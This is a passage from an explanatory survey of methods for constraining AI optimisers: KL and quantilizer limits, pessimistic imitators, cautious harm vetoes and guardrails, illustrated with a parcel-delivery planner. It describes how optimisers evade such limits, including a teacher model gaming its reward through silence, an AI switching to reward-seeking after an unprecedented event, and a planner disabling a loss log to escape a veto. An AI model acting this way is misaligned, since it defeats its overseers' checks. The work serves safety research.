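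Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. One rewarded a car for moving right, another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the third was a pinball game in which trapping the ball between two bumpers ran up the score. Systems trained only for reward gamed all three tasks, and quantilizers did better than they did on each. But quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only on the robot task, at $q=0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore overstated. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball task.

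*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose $q$. Lowering $q$ appears to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the van example, average harm rises from 0.11 at $q = 0.1$ to 0.18 at $q = 0.01$ and 0.91 at $q = 0.001$. The paper adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that also quantilize, though MIRI's summary suggests that a quantilizer would avoid handing decisions to a maximiser if doing so were bizarre under the reference distribution.

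The ratios multiply over successive decisions, so ten choices with $q=0.1$ can make a sequence ten billion times as likely as it is under the reference. Designers could apply the cap to whole plans, but they would need a reference that predicts whole plans accurately.

An easy way to approximate quantilizing a trained model is to draw $N$ plans from it and take the best, which makes no plan more than $N$ times as likely as it was under the model. With ten draws, the van planner chooses C 64% of the time, B 35%, D 0.9% and E 0.1%. Training a system to quantilize by itself is harder, and a participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called it an open problem.

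### What the trusted person can't do

The KL penalty and the quantilizer belong to one family. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* considers an AI that maximises reward minus a multiple of

$$D_\alpha(\pi\|p)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_x \pi(x)^\alpha p(x)^{1-\alpha}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. At $\alpha=2$, it is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues used in their penalty. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio $\pi(x)/p(x)$, and the best policy is a quantilizer. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the AI can put nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring plan with almost no penalty, as long as it leaves a tiny share for every other plan. A larger $\alpha$ therefore gives more protection against any single plan becoming much more likely than it is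 under $p$.

That protection reduces performance the most when the AI could do something that the reference almost never does. Suppose a person and an AI can both solve a Sudoku, but the AI can't follow the person's method. The AI's imitation of the person might fill in the grid correctly once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ would then succeed at most once in 100,000. A KL penalty allows the AI to solve the puzzle, but gives little assurance that it will do so as a person would.

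One reader of the later work on this problem argued that a limit based on human behaviour works only until you want something you couldn't do yourself. Another reader thought that rewards often extend to new situations better than behaviour does. For example, you might reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took steps no person would have thought of. This weakness of behaviour-based limits is serious for a scientist's assistant but probably minor for a delivery planner, whose work people already do well.

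### A model of a careful person

So far the reference has been the careful drivers' real behaviour. In practice, designers have to learn that behaviour from records, and Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL limit can fail when the reference is learned this way.

Training a reference model makes the KL divergence from the trusted person to the model small, and the penalty keeps the KL divergence from the AI to the model small. This doesn't guarantee that the AI is close to the person, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

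For example, suppose a careful driver never throws a parcel over a hedge, but the model gives this a probability of one in a thousand. The divergence from the driver to the model is only 0.001 nats. An AI that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the driver, because the AI sometimes does something the driver never does. If the AI throws every parcel over a hedge, its divergence from the model is still only 6.9 nats per parcel.

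A model trained on more data would presumably give the hedge a lower probability, but Cohen and his co-authors proved that even an ideal learner leaves room for the AI to do things the trusted person would not. Their learner, Solomonoff induction, uses every predictive model that a computer program could express and initially gives shorter programs more weight. It updates the weights as it receives data on the trusted person's behaviour, then uses them to average the models' predictions.

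Suppose something happens that has never happened before, which the paper calls an unprecedented event $E$. Let $U$ be the reward function and $v$ any target below the highest achievable expected reward. Some policy $\pi$ then beats the target while its divergence from the learned reference $\xi$, over the AI's whole remaining life, is less than

$$\big[d+K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h))\big]\ln 2\quad\text{nats}.$$

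Here $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, $h$ is the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant. The last term gives the program a number that it needs in its search for a policy that beats $v$. (The paper's theorem divides by $\log 2$, but its proof gives the multiplication shown here.)

The proof works by adding a switch to each model:

1. Take any model of the trusted person. Write a second program that copies it until $E$ happens and then pursues reward.
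2. The second program is longer by at most the number of bits in the square brackets, say $\Delta$. Its starting weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original.
3. Until $E$ happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. When $E$ happens, at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the reference's total weight predicts that the person will start pursuing reward. The AI can adopt this behaviour at a cost of at most $\Delta$ bits, or $\Delta\ln 2$ nats.

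In the parcel company's case, $E$ might be the first delivery of 2030. Every record of careful driving up to then also fits a driver who is careful until 2030 and throws parcels over hedges afterwards. If describing this switch takes 100 bits, the reference assigns it about the same probability as a hundred heads in a row. But the switch counts against the optimiser only once, as 69 nats, which averages 0.00007 nats per delivery over a million deliveries. A per-delivery limit that looks strict could therefore allow the whole change.

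An AI that can wait may imitate the reference, using none of its budget, until a suitable event occurs. The danger is greatest if the reward is so flawed that only harmful policies come close to the maximum. Cohen and colleagues consider an AI that could permanently secure maximum reward by taking control of how people deliver it.

More data improves the bound only because simple events happen and are then no longer new. Even after many years, the simplest new event takes just slightly longer to describe, because reaching a future date is always new and some very distant dates have short descriptions. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as $\log\log\log t$. That event may be extremely far off, however, so the result is less alarming for a system that runs briefly than for one that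 runs indefinitely.

Limiting total-variation distance instead of KL divergence can be worse. Even when the reference is perfect, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward. With a limit of 0.1, the van planner could move ten percentage points of probability from returning parcels to throwing them over hedges. A KL limit rules out any action to which the reference gives zero probability, but a good Bayesian learner hardly ever gives anything zero probability.

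### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and his colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. An AI played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, played the student. Another model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

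Mixtral also served as the teacher's reference policy. The researchers first tried penalising the teacher for divergence at each token. The penalty stopped constraining the teacher once it found a rewarding strategy, and raising the penalty enough to prevent this kept the teacher from learning anything. They therefore built a network that kept the total divergence per episode within a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, but discarded one of the four because the teacher had learned too little.

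The trained teachers drifted towards saying nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more of them. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early on to establish mutual silence, which then took little to maintain. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the teacher couldn't make the student stay silent every time, but it still used most of its budget trying.

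OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model against 10-nat teacher | Untrained, 84.7% | Untrained, 71.0% |
| Untrained model against 20-nat teacher | Untrained, 88.7% | Untrained, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

The researchers then doubled the length of the episodes without increasing the total divergence budget, which halved the divergence allowed to the teacher per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with a budget of 20. The researchers concluded that developers should watch the total divergence over a whole episode.

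A budget of 10 nats would allow a teacher to always do something that the reference does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent after a student said something like "I didn't want to bother you," so the trained teacher was probably further from real people than from Mixtral. This is a plausible guess about the training data.

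The experiment didn't confirm the whole argument. The theorem relies on policies that nearly maximise reward being simple to describe. Silence is simple and probably maximises this reward, but its simplicity doesn't come from maximising the reward. The researchers say they did not verify this step. They also didn't test a switch in behaviour after an unprecedented event, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian learner. The experiment does show that an optimiser can find a simple behaviour that the reference model failed to rule out and make it common with only a small penalty.

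The paper's claim that all leading language models use a KL penalty of this kind is too broad. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that developers sometimes omit the penalty, as with GLM-4.5 and Olmo. Omitting it doesn't avoid the problem, because the optimiser can then move even further from the reference model.

### Asking when the models disagree

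As a remedy, Cohen and his co-authors propose a more cautious reference, the *pessimistic imitator* from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person gives it, whereas an ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its models.

To decide which models are plausible, it ranks them by their posterior weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If $\mathcal M_\alpha$ is the resulting set, then

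$$\nu_\alpha(a)=\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_\alpha}\nu(a).$$

Suppose two plausible models predict what a careful driver will do with a parcel in an unfamiliar lobby. One gives 70% to leaving it with the concierge and 30% to taking it back. The other gives 50% to the concierge, 49% to taking it back and 1% to leaving it on the stairs. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, which is 50% for the concierge, 30% for taking the parcel back and zero for the stairs. These add up to 80%, so it asks the driver what to do the remaining 20% of the time, and it would ask more often if the models disagreed more.

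The safety proof takes one line. If the true description of the person, $\mu$, is among the plausible models, the minimum can't exceed it, so

$$\nu_\alpha(a)\leq\mu(a)\ \text{for every } a,\quad\text{and therefore}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\nu_\alpha)\geq\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu).$$

An AI that stays within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the real person, so it can never do anything that the real person has zero probability of doing. The paper summarises this by changing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

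The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight. If $w$ is one in a million, setting $\alpha$ to one in a hundred million makes that probability at least 99%. But nobody knows $w$, and choosing a very small $\alpha$ to be safe keeps more models in the set and leads to more questions. If no model in the set describes the person correctly, the proof doesn't apply. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this will often happen in practice.

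They also proved that requests for help become rare over time, though the bound is enormous. It limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to

$$|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions. In their own toy example, an imitator learns to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. It starts with 531,441 equally plausible models of the human agent, and $\alpha$ is $10^{-14}$. The bound is then about $2\times10^{50}$. In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps, the imitator actually asked for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. Asking may therefore be affordable when the models are this simple and one of them is right.

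An optimiser that uses this reference must also be able to stop and ask, because every available action may have a minimum probability of zero. Designers can encourage it to act when it can by giving no reward for unfinished tasks. Cohen and colleagues expect such a system to be decently superhuman without being catastrophic, but concede that the limit could hold back its performance. Cohen and Hutter argued informally in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) that a different design, a reward-seeking agent with a pessimistic view of the world, might modestly exceed its human mentor, whereas an imitator would mostly do what the mentor does.

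Nobody has a practical way to compute the pessimistic imitator. The definition requires a search through a vast set of models, but ordinary training produces only one set of weights. An ensemble of separately trained models could approximate the plausible set, but Cohen and his co-authors hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic. The ensemble might not include the one model that would give a dangerous action zero probability.

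### Attempts to make it practical

The closest working method is probably *consensus sampling*, from Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. It takes $k$ models, of which designers believe that at least $s$ are safe without knowing which. The procedure picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and asks every model how probable that answer was. It accepts the answer with probability

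$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}.$$

If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after $R$ failures it gives no answer. With $s=1$ and a single attempt, it produces each answer with the lowest probability that any model gives it, as the pessimistic imitator does. In general, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models. This bound holds even if designers haven't defined "unsafe".

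Kalai and his co-authors tested consensus sampling on hidden messages, which people can't detect by looking at the output. Two sources generated ordinary images, while a third hid a fictitious credit card number in each of its images. Choosing a source at random would return an unsafe image a third of the time. Across 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It returned no image 37% of the time when allowed one attempt, but always returned one when allowed four. The test was easy because the third source's images stood out: it gave them a probability of one and everything else zero. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%.

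The method needs safe models that assign similar probabilities to the same answers. This is realistic for a yes-or-no decision, but two harmless language models may word a long answer so differently that they rarely give high probability to the same text. This overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the answer, and the procedure then rejects nearly every answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) adds that an attacker who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken the protection. It proposes recording how often the procedure accepts samples and excluding models that appear unsafe for a task.

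A reader of the paper on KL limits suggested comparing behaviour at several levels of detail, so that a summary of the AI's conversation would also have to look normal. A teacher's silence adds only a small KL penalty at each token, but the summary "the teacher ignored the student" might be very unusual. The reader wasn't sure that the comparison would distinguish bad plans from good but unusual ones, and proposed testing it.

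Designers could also make the reward cautious instead of changing the reference policy. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), training a language model on an ordinary reward model went much better with a KL penalty than without one. With a reward model trained to give pessimistic scores, the language model did better without the penalty. A cautious reward may therefore partly replace a reference policy, without requiring the AI to behave like anyone in particular.

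## Vetoing actions on a cautious estimate of harm

Vetoing actions based on their estimated harm can limit an AI that nobody expects to behave like a person, but it depends on the estimate being accurate. The parcel company's concept model estimated the harm of recycling bins at 0.05, within the limit of 0.10, when the true figure was 0.90. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose replacing the single estimate with the highest one that any plausible theory of the world supports.

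They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, it avoids a danger only when most members agree with that person. If it instead acts on the highest estimate of harm from any member, the true harm can't exceed that estimate, because the member with the correct theory is on the committee. Real theories don't all fit the data equally well, and one absurd theory shouldn't be able to block everything, so the designers need a rule for excluding members.

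### Three theories about a bin

Suppose the company considers three theories about bins on collection day. Each had a prior probability of one third, and the posteriors below reflect the company's records so far.

| Theory | Posterior | Harm of using the bin | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lorry comes after customers get home | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.0076 |
| The lorry comes after customers get home, but rain gets into the bins | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.0060 |
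| The lorry comes before customers get home | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.0360 |

The average estimate is the sum of the last column, about 0.05, so a veto that uses the average accepts the bin.

For independent data, meaning observations drawn separately from one unchanging distribution, Bengio and colleagues pick the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product of posterior and harm, and use its harm estimate. Here that is the early lorry, so the estimate is 0.90 and the veto blocks the bin. If $\tau^*$ is the true theory, $D$ the data, $x$ the proposed action and $H=1$ means that harm occurs, then after enough observations

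$$P(H=1\mid x,\tau^*,D)\;\leq\;P(H=1\mid x,\tilde\tau,D).$$

The proof relies on the true theory eventually having the highest posterior. Any other theory that wins on the product then has a lower posterior than the true one, so its harm estimate must be at least as high as the true theory's. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations this takes, so the company could never be sure that the guarantee had taken effect. The theorem also requires every theory to make different predictions, since data can't distinguish between two theories that predict the same things.

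A planner's choices affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. For such data, the method's estimate of harm is the highest predicted by any theory in the pessimistic imitator's plausible set. A theory belongs to this set if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. With $\alpha=0.01$, all three theories stay in the set and the estimate is 0.90. With $\alpha=0.05$, the early-lorry theory is excluded, the estimate falls to 0.03, and the company loses nearly all the parcels it leaves in bins.

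If $\mathcal I_\alpha$ is the plausible set and $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$P(H=1\mid x,\tau^*,D)\;\leq\;\max_{\tau\in\mathcal I_\alpha}P(H=1\mid x,\tau,D)$$

for every action at every time. To have 95% confidence with a starting probability of one third, the company needs $\alpha$ below 0.05/3, or about 0.017.

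The veto can also block the trial that would test whether the lorry comes early. If a driver left one parcel in a bin on collection day and it survived, the posterior probability of an early lorry would fall from 0.04 to about 0.004, and with $\alpha=0.01$ the veto would no longer apply. The planner isn't allowed to try this, so the company has to learn about the lorry some other way, perhaps from the council's timetable.

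### Why the true theory stays in the set

The proof follows the quantity $W=1/P(\tau^*\mid D)$, which grows as belief in the true theory shrinks. When an observation $z$ arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies $W$ by $m(z)/\tau^*(z)$, where $\tau^*(z)$ is the probability that the true theory gave to $z$ and $m(z)$ is the average over all theories, weighted by their posteriors. The observations really come from $\tau^*$, so the expected multiplier is

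$$\sum_{z:\,\tau^*(z)>0}\tau^*(z)\,\frac{m(z)}{\tau^*(z)}\;\leq\;\sum_z m(z)=1.$$

On average, then, $W$ never rises. This makes $W$ a *supermartingale*, which Bengio and colleagues compare to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value, you could buy at the start, sell if it got there, and expect to make money. So the chance is at most 5%. In general, the chance of $W$ ever growing by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$, a result called Ville's inequality.

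In the bin example, if the early lorry is the true theory, $W$ starts at 3 and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 60, which corresponds to a posterior of 0.017. As long as $W$ stays below 60, the true theory's posterior is above $\alpha$. It then always passes the test for the plausible set, because the combined posterior in that test can't exceed 1, and so the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true theory's.

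Without the plausible set, the same argument gives a weaker bound, in which the company divides the largest product of posterior and harm by $\delta P(\tau^*)$. For the bin, that would be 0.036/0.0167, or about 2.2, which is useless as an upper limit on a probability.

A small $\alpha$ protects false theories as well as the true one. A false theory might match the truth on every delivery so far but predict disaster the first time a driver visits a houseboat. Ordinary deliveries provide no evidence against it, so it could block visits to houseboats indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

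### The exploding bandit

They tested the bounds on a *bandit*, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses between the arms of a slot machine. Each of the ten arms had a visible list of ten binary features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features were rewarded, and an arm's reward was the number of those features it had plus random noise. The agent started with all 1,024 possible hidden lists equally likely, updated its beliefs after every reward, and favoured arms with high expected rewards.

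The bandit exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four *guardrails*, which reject an arm if its estimated chance of explosion is above a limit. Episodes lasted up to 25 steps and ended early if the bandit exploded or the guardrail rejected every arm.

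| Guardrail's estimate | What happened |
|---|---|
| True probability of explosion, which no real system would know | Almost no deaths with a strict limit, many with a limit of 0.1 |
| Posterior average | No deaths with a strict limit, frequent deaths with looser ones |
| Highest in the plausible set | Depended strongly on $\alpha$ |
| Theory with the largest product of posterior and harm | About as cautious as the plausible set with a small $\alpha$ |

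Even perfect knowledge doesn't help if the limit is too loose. An agent that took a 10% risk at every step would die in 93% of full-length episodes.

With $\alpha$ near 0, the plausible-set guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent. Raising $\alpha$ increased the reward up to a point, but with a limit of 0.1, early deaths began to reduce it when $\alpha$ was high. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the guardrail to the average in this game, unless the designer is willing to give up most of the reward to avoid deaths.

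The formal guarantee also holds only for small, cautious values of $\alpha$. Each hidden list has a starting probability of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and above 0.001 the theorem gives no guarantee. In a separate test with no guardrail and no explosions, a large $\alpha$ still produced cautious estimates at or above the true risk more often than the theorem requires. But that good overall record came from safer arms, and the method usually underestimated the risk of arms whose true risk was 50%.

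The game is also small enough to check all 1,024 hypotheses. For a realistic set of theories, even the posterior is hard to compute, and Bengio and colleagues expect the plausible set to be much harder to approximate. They hope to train neural networks to approximate both. But such a network would make errors, and they ask how to ensure that an agent doesn't learn to find loopholes in it. The theorem doesn't address this problem because it assumes exact posteriors.

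### Harm that leaves no record

Theories about harm are learned from records, which can be wrong. Suppose that in one of the company's theories $H=1$ means that a parcel was lost, and in another it means that the complaints log shows a loss. As long as the log is accurate, both theories predict the same data, so their relative probabilities don't change and the system can't learn which meaning its designers intended.

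When the log first fails, the evidence favours the wrong theory. Suppose the two theories start equally probable, and the planner finds a way to switch off the log before leaving parcels in bins. For each such delivery, the theory about real losses gives an empty log a 10% probability, while the theory about recorded losses gives it nearly 100%. After two deliveries, the posterior of the theory about real losses is just under 0.01. With $\alpha=0.01$, that theory drops out of the plausible set, and the veto then permits any loss that nobody records.

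Bengio and colleagues propose to prevent the first failure. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories very probably stay in the plausible set as long as the log has worked. If tampering with the log is also harmful under the theory about real harm, the veto can block the planner's first attempt to switch the log off and, by the same reasoning, every later attempt.

This is a sensible use of the cautious rule, but it depends on a history without faults or tampering. A scanner that breaks by accident produces the same misleading evidence as one that a planner disables. The designers also need a theory of tampering that covers forms nobody has yet seen, and tampering is about as hard to define as harm.

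### If none of the theories is true

Both bounds assume *realisability*, meaning that the true theory is in the set and has a starting probability above zero. An unsigned online critique, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, accepts the proofs but argues that this condition is as hard to establish as safety itself. To know that some theory in the set correctly describes the world wherever harm is concerned, you would have to know that the system's world model is adequate, which was the original problem. The critique adds that if the condition fails, there is "no graceful degradation" and the bound guarantees nothing.

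A partial reply in the original paper is that, when the data are independent and no theory in the set is true, belief still converges on the theories closest to the truth, as measured by the KL divergence from the true distribution of observations to the theory's. The system therefore ends up with the best predictors it has, but the theory that best predicts the data overall may predict harm poorly.

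Suppose the company has two imperfect theories. The first predicts each of 10,000 daily traffic readings better by 0.001 nats, but puts the probability of harm from leaving a parcel in a bin at 0.03. The second correctly puts it at 0.90. If drivers leave one parcel a day in a bin, the first theory gains 10 nats a day on traffic and loses about 2.8 on the bin. Belief soon converges on the first theory, which underestimates the probability of harm thirtyfold.

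Belief may also never settle, as in an example in the paper's appendix where two wrong theories are equally close to the truth. In the company's terms, suppose one theory predicts that 90% of parcels left in a certain lobby disappear, the other predicts 10%, and the true figure is 50%. Random runs of lost or safe parcels then shift belief back and forth between the theories forever. With equal starting probabilities and $\alpha=0.01$, the 90% theory drops out as soon as safe parcels outnumber lost ones by three, which is certain to happen eventually. The cautious estimate is then 10%, so a veto with a limit of 0.10 would allow deliveries to a lobby where half the parcels disappear.

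These examples support the critique, but its claim that nothing degrades gracefully goes too far. The supermartingale argument also works for a theory that is only nearly right. Suppose a theory $\tau'$ always gives what happens at least $1-\epsilon$ times its true probability. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, its posterior after any number $t$ of observations is at least

$$\delta\,P(\tau')\,(1-\epsilon)^t,$$

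whether or not the true theory is in the set. If $\tau'$ also never underestimates harm by more than 0.02, the cautious estimate is at most 0.02 too low for as long as $\tau'$ stays plausible. With $\epsilon=0.001$, the last factor is 37% after 1,000 observations but only 0.005% after 10,000. A designer can therefore get a guarantee for a limited period by choosing a smaller $\alpha$, though someone still has to establish that $\tau'$ is this accurate.

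The charge of circularity is also too strong for narrow questions. The company can be sure that the lorry comes during one of the 24 hours of the day without knowing which. For open-ended questions, designers could use the vast set of theories in Solomonoff induction, but then each theory starts with very little probability. If the true one takes 100 bits to describe and starts at $2^{-100}$, 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ below about $4\times10^{-32}$. Almost any strange theory that fits the records could then cause a veto. A broader set makes realisability more believable, but it also makes the system refuse more harmless actions.

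### LawZero's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that aims to build a predictor of this kind. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the predictor as part of a design called Scientist AI. The predictor estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Its training data separate measurements and proofs from things that people have merely said, so it treats a claim on a website as something to explain, without having to accept it as true or imitate it. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer, so that it has no incentive to skew its answers to influence events.

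The predictor also serves as its own guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, it estimates the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It then withholds the answer if

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{release}}}{1-p_{\text{release}}}-\log\frac{p_{\text{withhold}}}{1-p_{\text{withhold}}}$$

reaches a threshold. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the system gives no answer. If the chance of harm were 0.1% without the answer, the difference in log-odds would be about 6.

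This rule is strict about risks that start small. Raising a risk from 0.001% to 0.01% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising one from 30% to 40% adds only 0.4. The rule also uses the posterior average rather than the highest estimate in a plausible set, so any extra caution has to come from the threshold. The bandit results suggest this may lose little in practice, but the bound for the theory that gives the highest estimate no longer applies.

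The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that misjudges harm in a coordinated way:

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\;\leq\;C\,R.$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and $C$ is the most by which training can multiply that share. The proof is a few lines of algebra, and how much the result guarantees depends on whether $C$ and $R$ are small. Bengio and colleagues expect $C$ to be small because nothing in training rewards a predictor for being dangerous. To illustrate $R$, they describe a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users before it caused the harm in question. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would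 be $10^{-20000}$.

The paper presents this only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. Still, the illustration makes danger look much rarer than it may be. A predictor with one blind spot, such as failing to detect that users are slowly becoming dependent, could misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason, and 1% of predictors might well share a blind spot. The paper says that nobody can directly compute $C$ or $R$ in practice. It proposes searching for dangerous predictors with similar losses, which could refute the claim that $R$ is small but couldn't confirm it.

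The theorem avoids the realisability problem by measuring danger with the ideal posterior's predictions. If that posterior fails to predict a hazard, a predictor that copies it perfectly still counts as safe. The argument that the predictor will be accurate about the real world does assume that the set of models contains a correct one, on the grounds that computer programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific theory. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

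A long series of answers can be unsafe even if each answer passes the check. A hundred releases that each add 0.1 to the log-odds could together raise a risk from 0.001% to 18%. The paper therefore also assumes that the ideal posterior, with its guardrail, would keep total risk acceptable over the whole deployment.

The evidence doesn't yet support a senior director's claim, quoted in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that Scientist AI is "the ideal solution" for monitoring and restraining the most advanced AI systems. The paper reports no experiments, and it excludes adversarial questions and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. An agent that needs the guardrail's approval may well search for plans whose harm the guardrail underestimates, as the parcel planner did with the bins. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save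 the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that can be attached to existing models. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still being built.

### When refusing is itself dangerous

LawZero's rule treats withholding an answer as the safe choice, and a delivery company can usually treat returning a parcel to the depot the same way. But if the parcel contains insulin that a customer needs tonight, taking it back could do more harm than leaving it on a porch. The LawZero paper acknowledges that an agent needs a cautious default action for such cases but doesn't work out how to find one.

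Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, train a guardrail to supply that action. Their method, ReGuard, borrows the idea of a safety filter from control engineering. A *margin* measures how far the system is from failure. For an AI that shops for you, it might be your budget minus the cost of what is in the cart. The safety value of a situation $z$ is the smallest margin that the system will ever reach if it does its best to avoid failure from then on:

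$$V(z)=\max_\pi\;\min_{t\geq0}\;\ell(s_t),$$

where $\pi$ is a policy and $\ell(s_t)$ is the margin at time $t$. If the value is negative, failure has become unavoidable. Reinforcement learning trains a small language model to estimate this value for each possible action and to choose the safest one. At run time, the agent acts freely until its proposed action has a negative estimate, and ReGuard then substitutes its own.

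In a driving simulation, a language model had to steer around obstacles using only a written description of the road. The table shows how often different systems reached the goal when they did all the steering.

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail that sees the true state of the simulation | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's verdicts on single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
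| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The researchers then used ReGuard to protect other language models while they drove, and compared it with a classifier that could only stop the car. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before a crash. It didn't help more cars reach the goal, and a real car at speed can't simply be removed from the road. Adding a separately trained recovery policy barely helped, because the classifier looked only one step ahead and often raised the alarm too late to prevent a crash. ReGuard learned when to intervene and what to do next together, so it tended to act while recovery was still possible.

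In a shopping task with a $50 budget, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget, the same as GPT-4o, while an eight-billion-parameter Llama model kept five. When ReGuard could only advise a simulated human driver, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, although the researchers had given ReGuard the correct manoeuvre and it only had to word the advice.

ReGuard's estimates still contain the kind of error that a cautious veto is meant to prevent. In the driving task, it approved 99% of the actions from which it could recover but recognised only 56% of those from which it couldn't, so it often overestimated its ability to rescue the car. It relies on a single learned estimate, with no rival theories to reveal uncertainty. Its training also requires a simulator that reports failures reliably, which Pandya and his co-authors acknowledge many tasks for AI agents don't yet have.

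## Updating the model without letting the AI steer the update

A concept model that passed its tests last year may fail them now. Suppose the parcel company expands into a city where many buildings have parcel lockers, which were not in its classifier's training data, while the planner starts proposing drops that the careful drivers never made. If the company freezes the classifier, the classifier will make more and more mistakes. But if the company keeps retraining it, the planner can influence the model that limits it, because the planner's behaviour affects which drops people label and what they see when they label them. Armstrong's 2015 procedure avoided this by switching off the first AI before transferring its definition of "human", but the definition then stopped improving.

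### The updating loop

A company that wants to keep its model current can work in rounds:

1. Collect a random sample of the plans that the current planner proposes, including some that the model rejected.
2. Have people label them, where possible by checking what happened to the parcel.
3. Retrain the concept model on the old and new labels.
4. Recheck the threshold, since a score of 0.10 from the new model may not mean what it meant before, and repeat the held-out tests.
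5. Let the planner resume under the new model until the next round is due, or until there are signs of exploitation.

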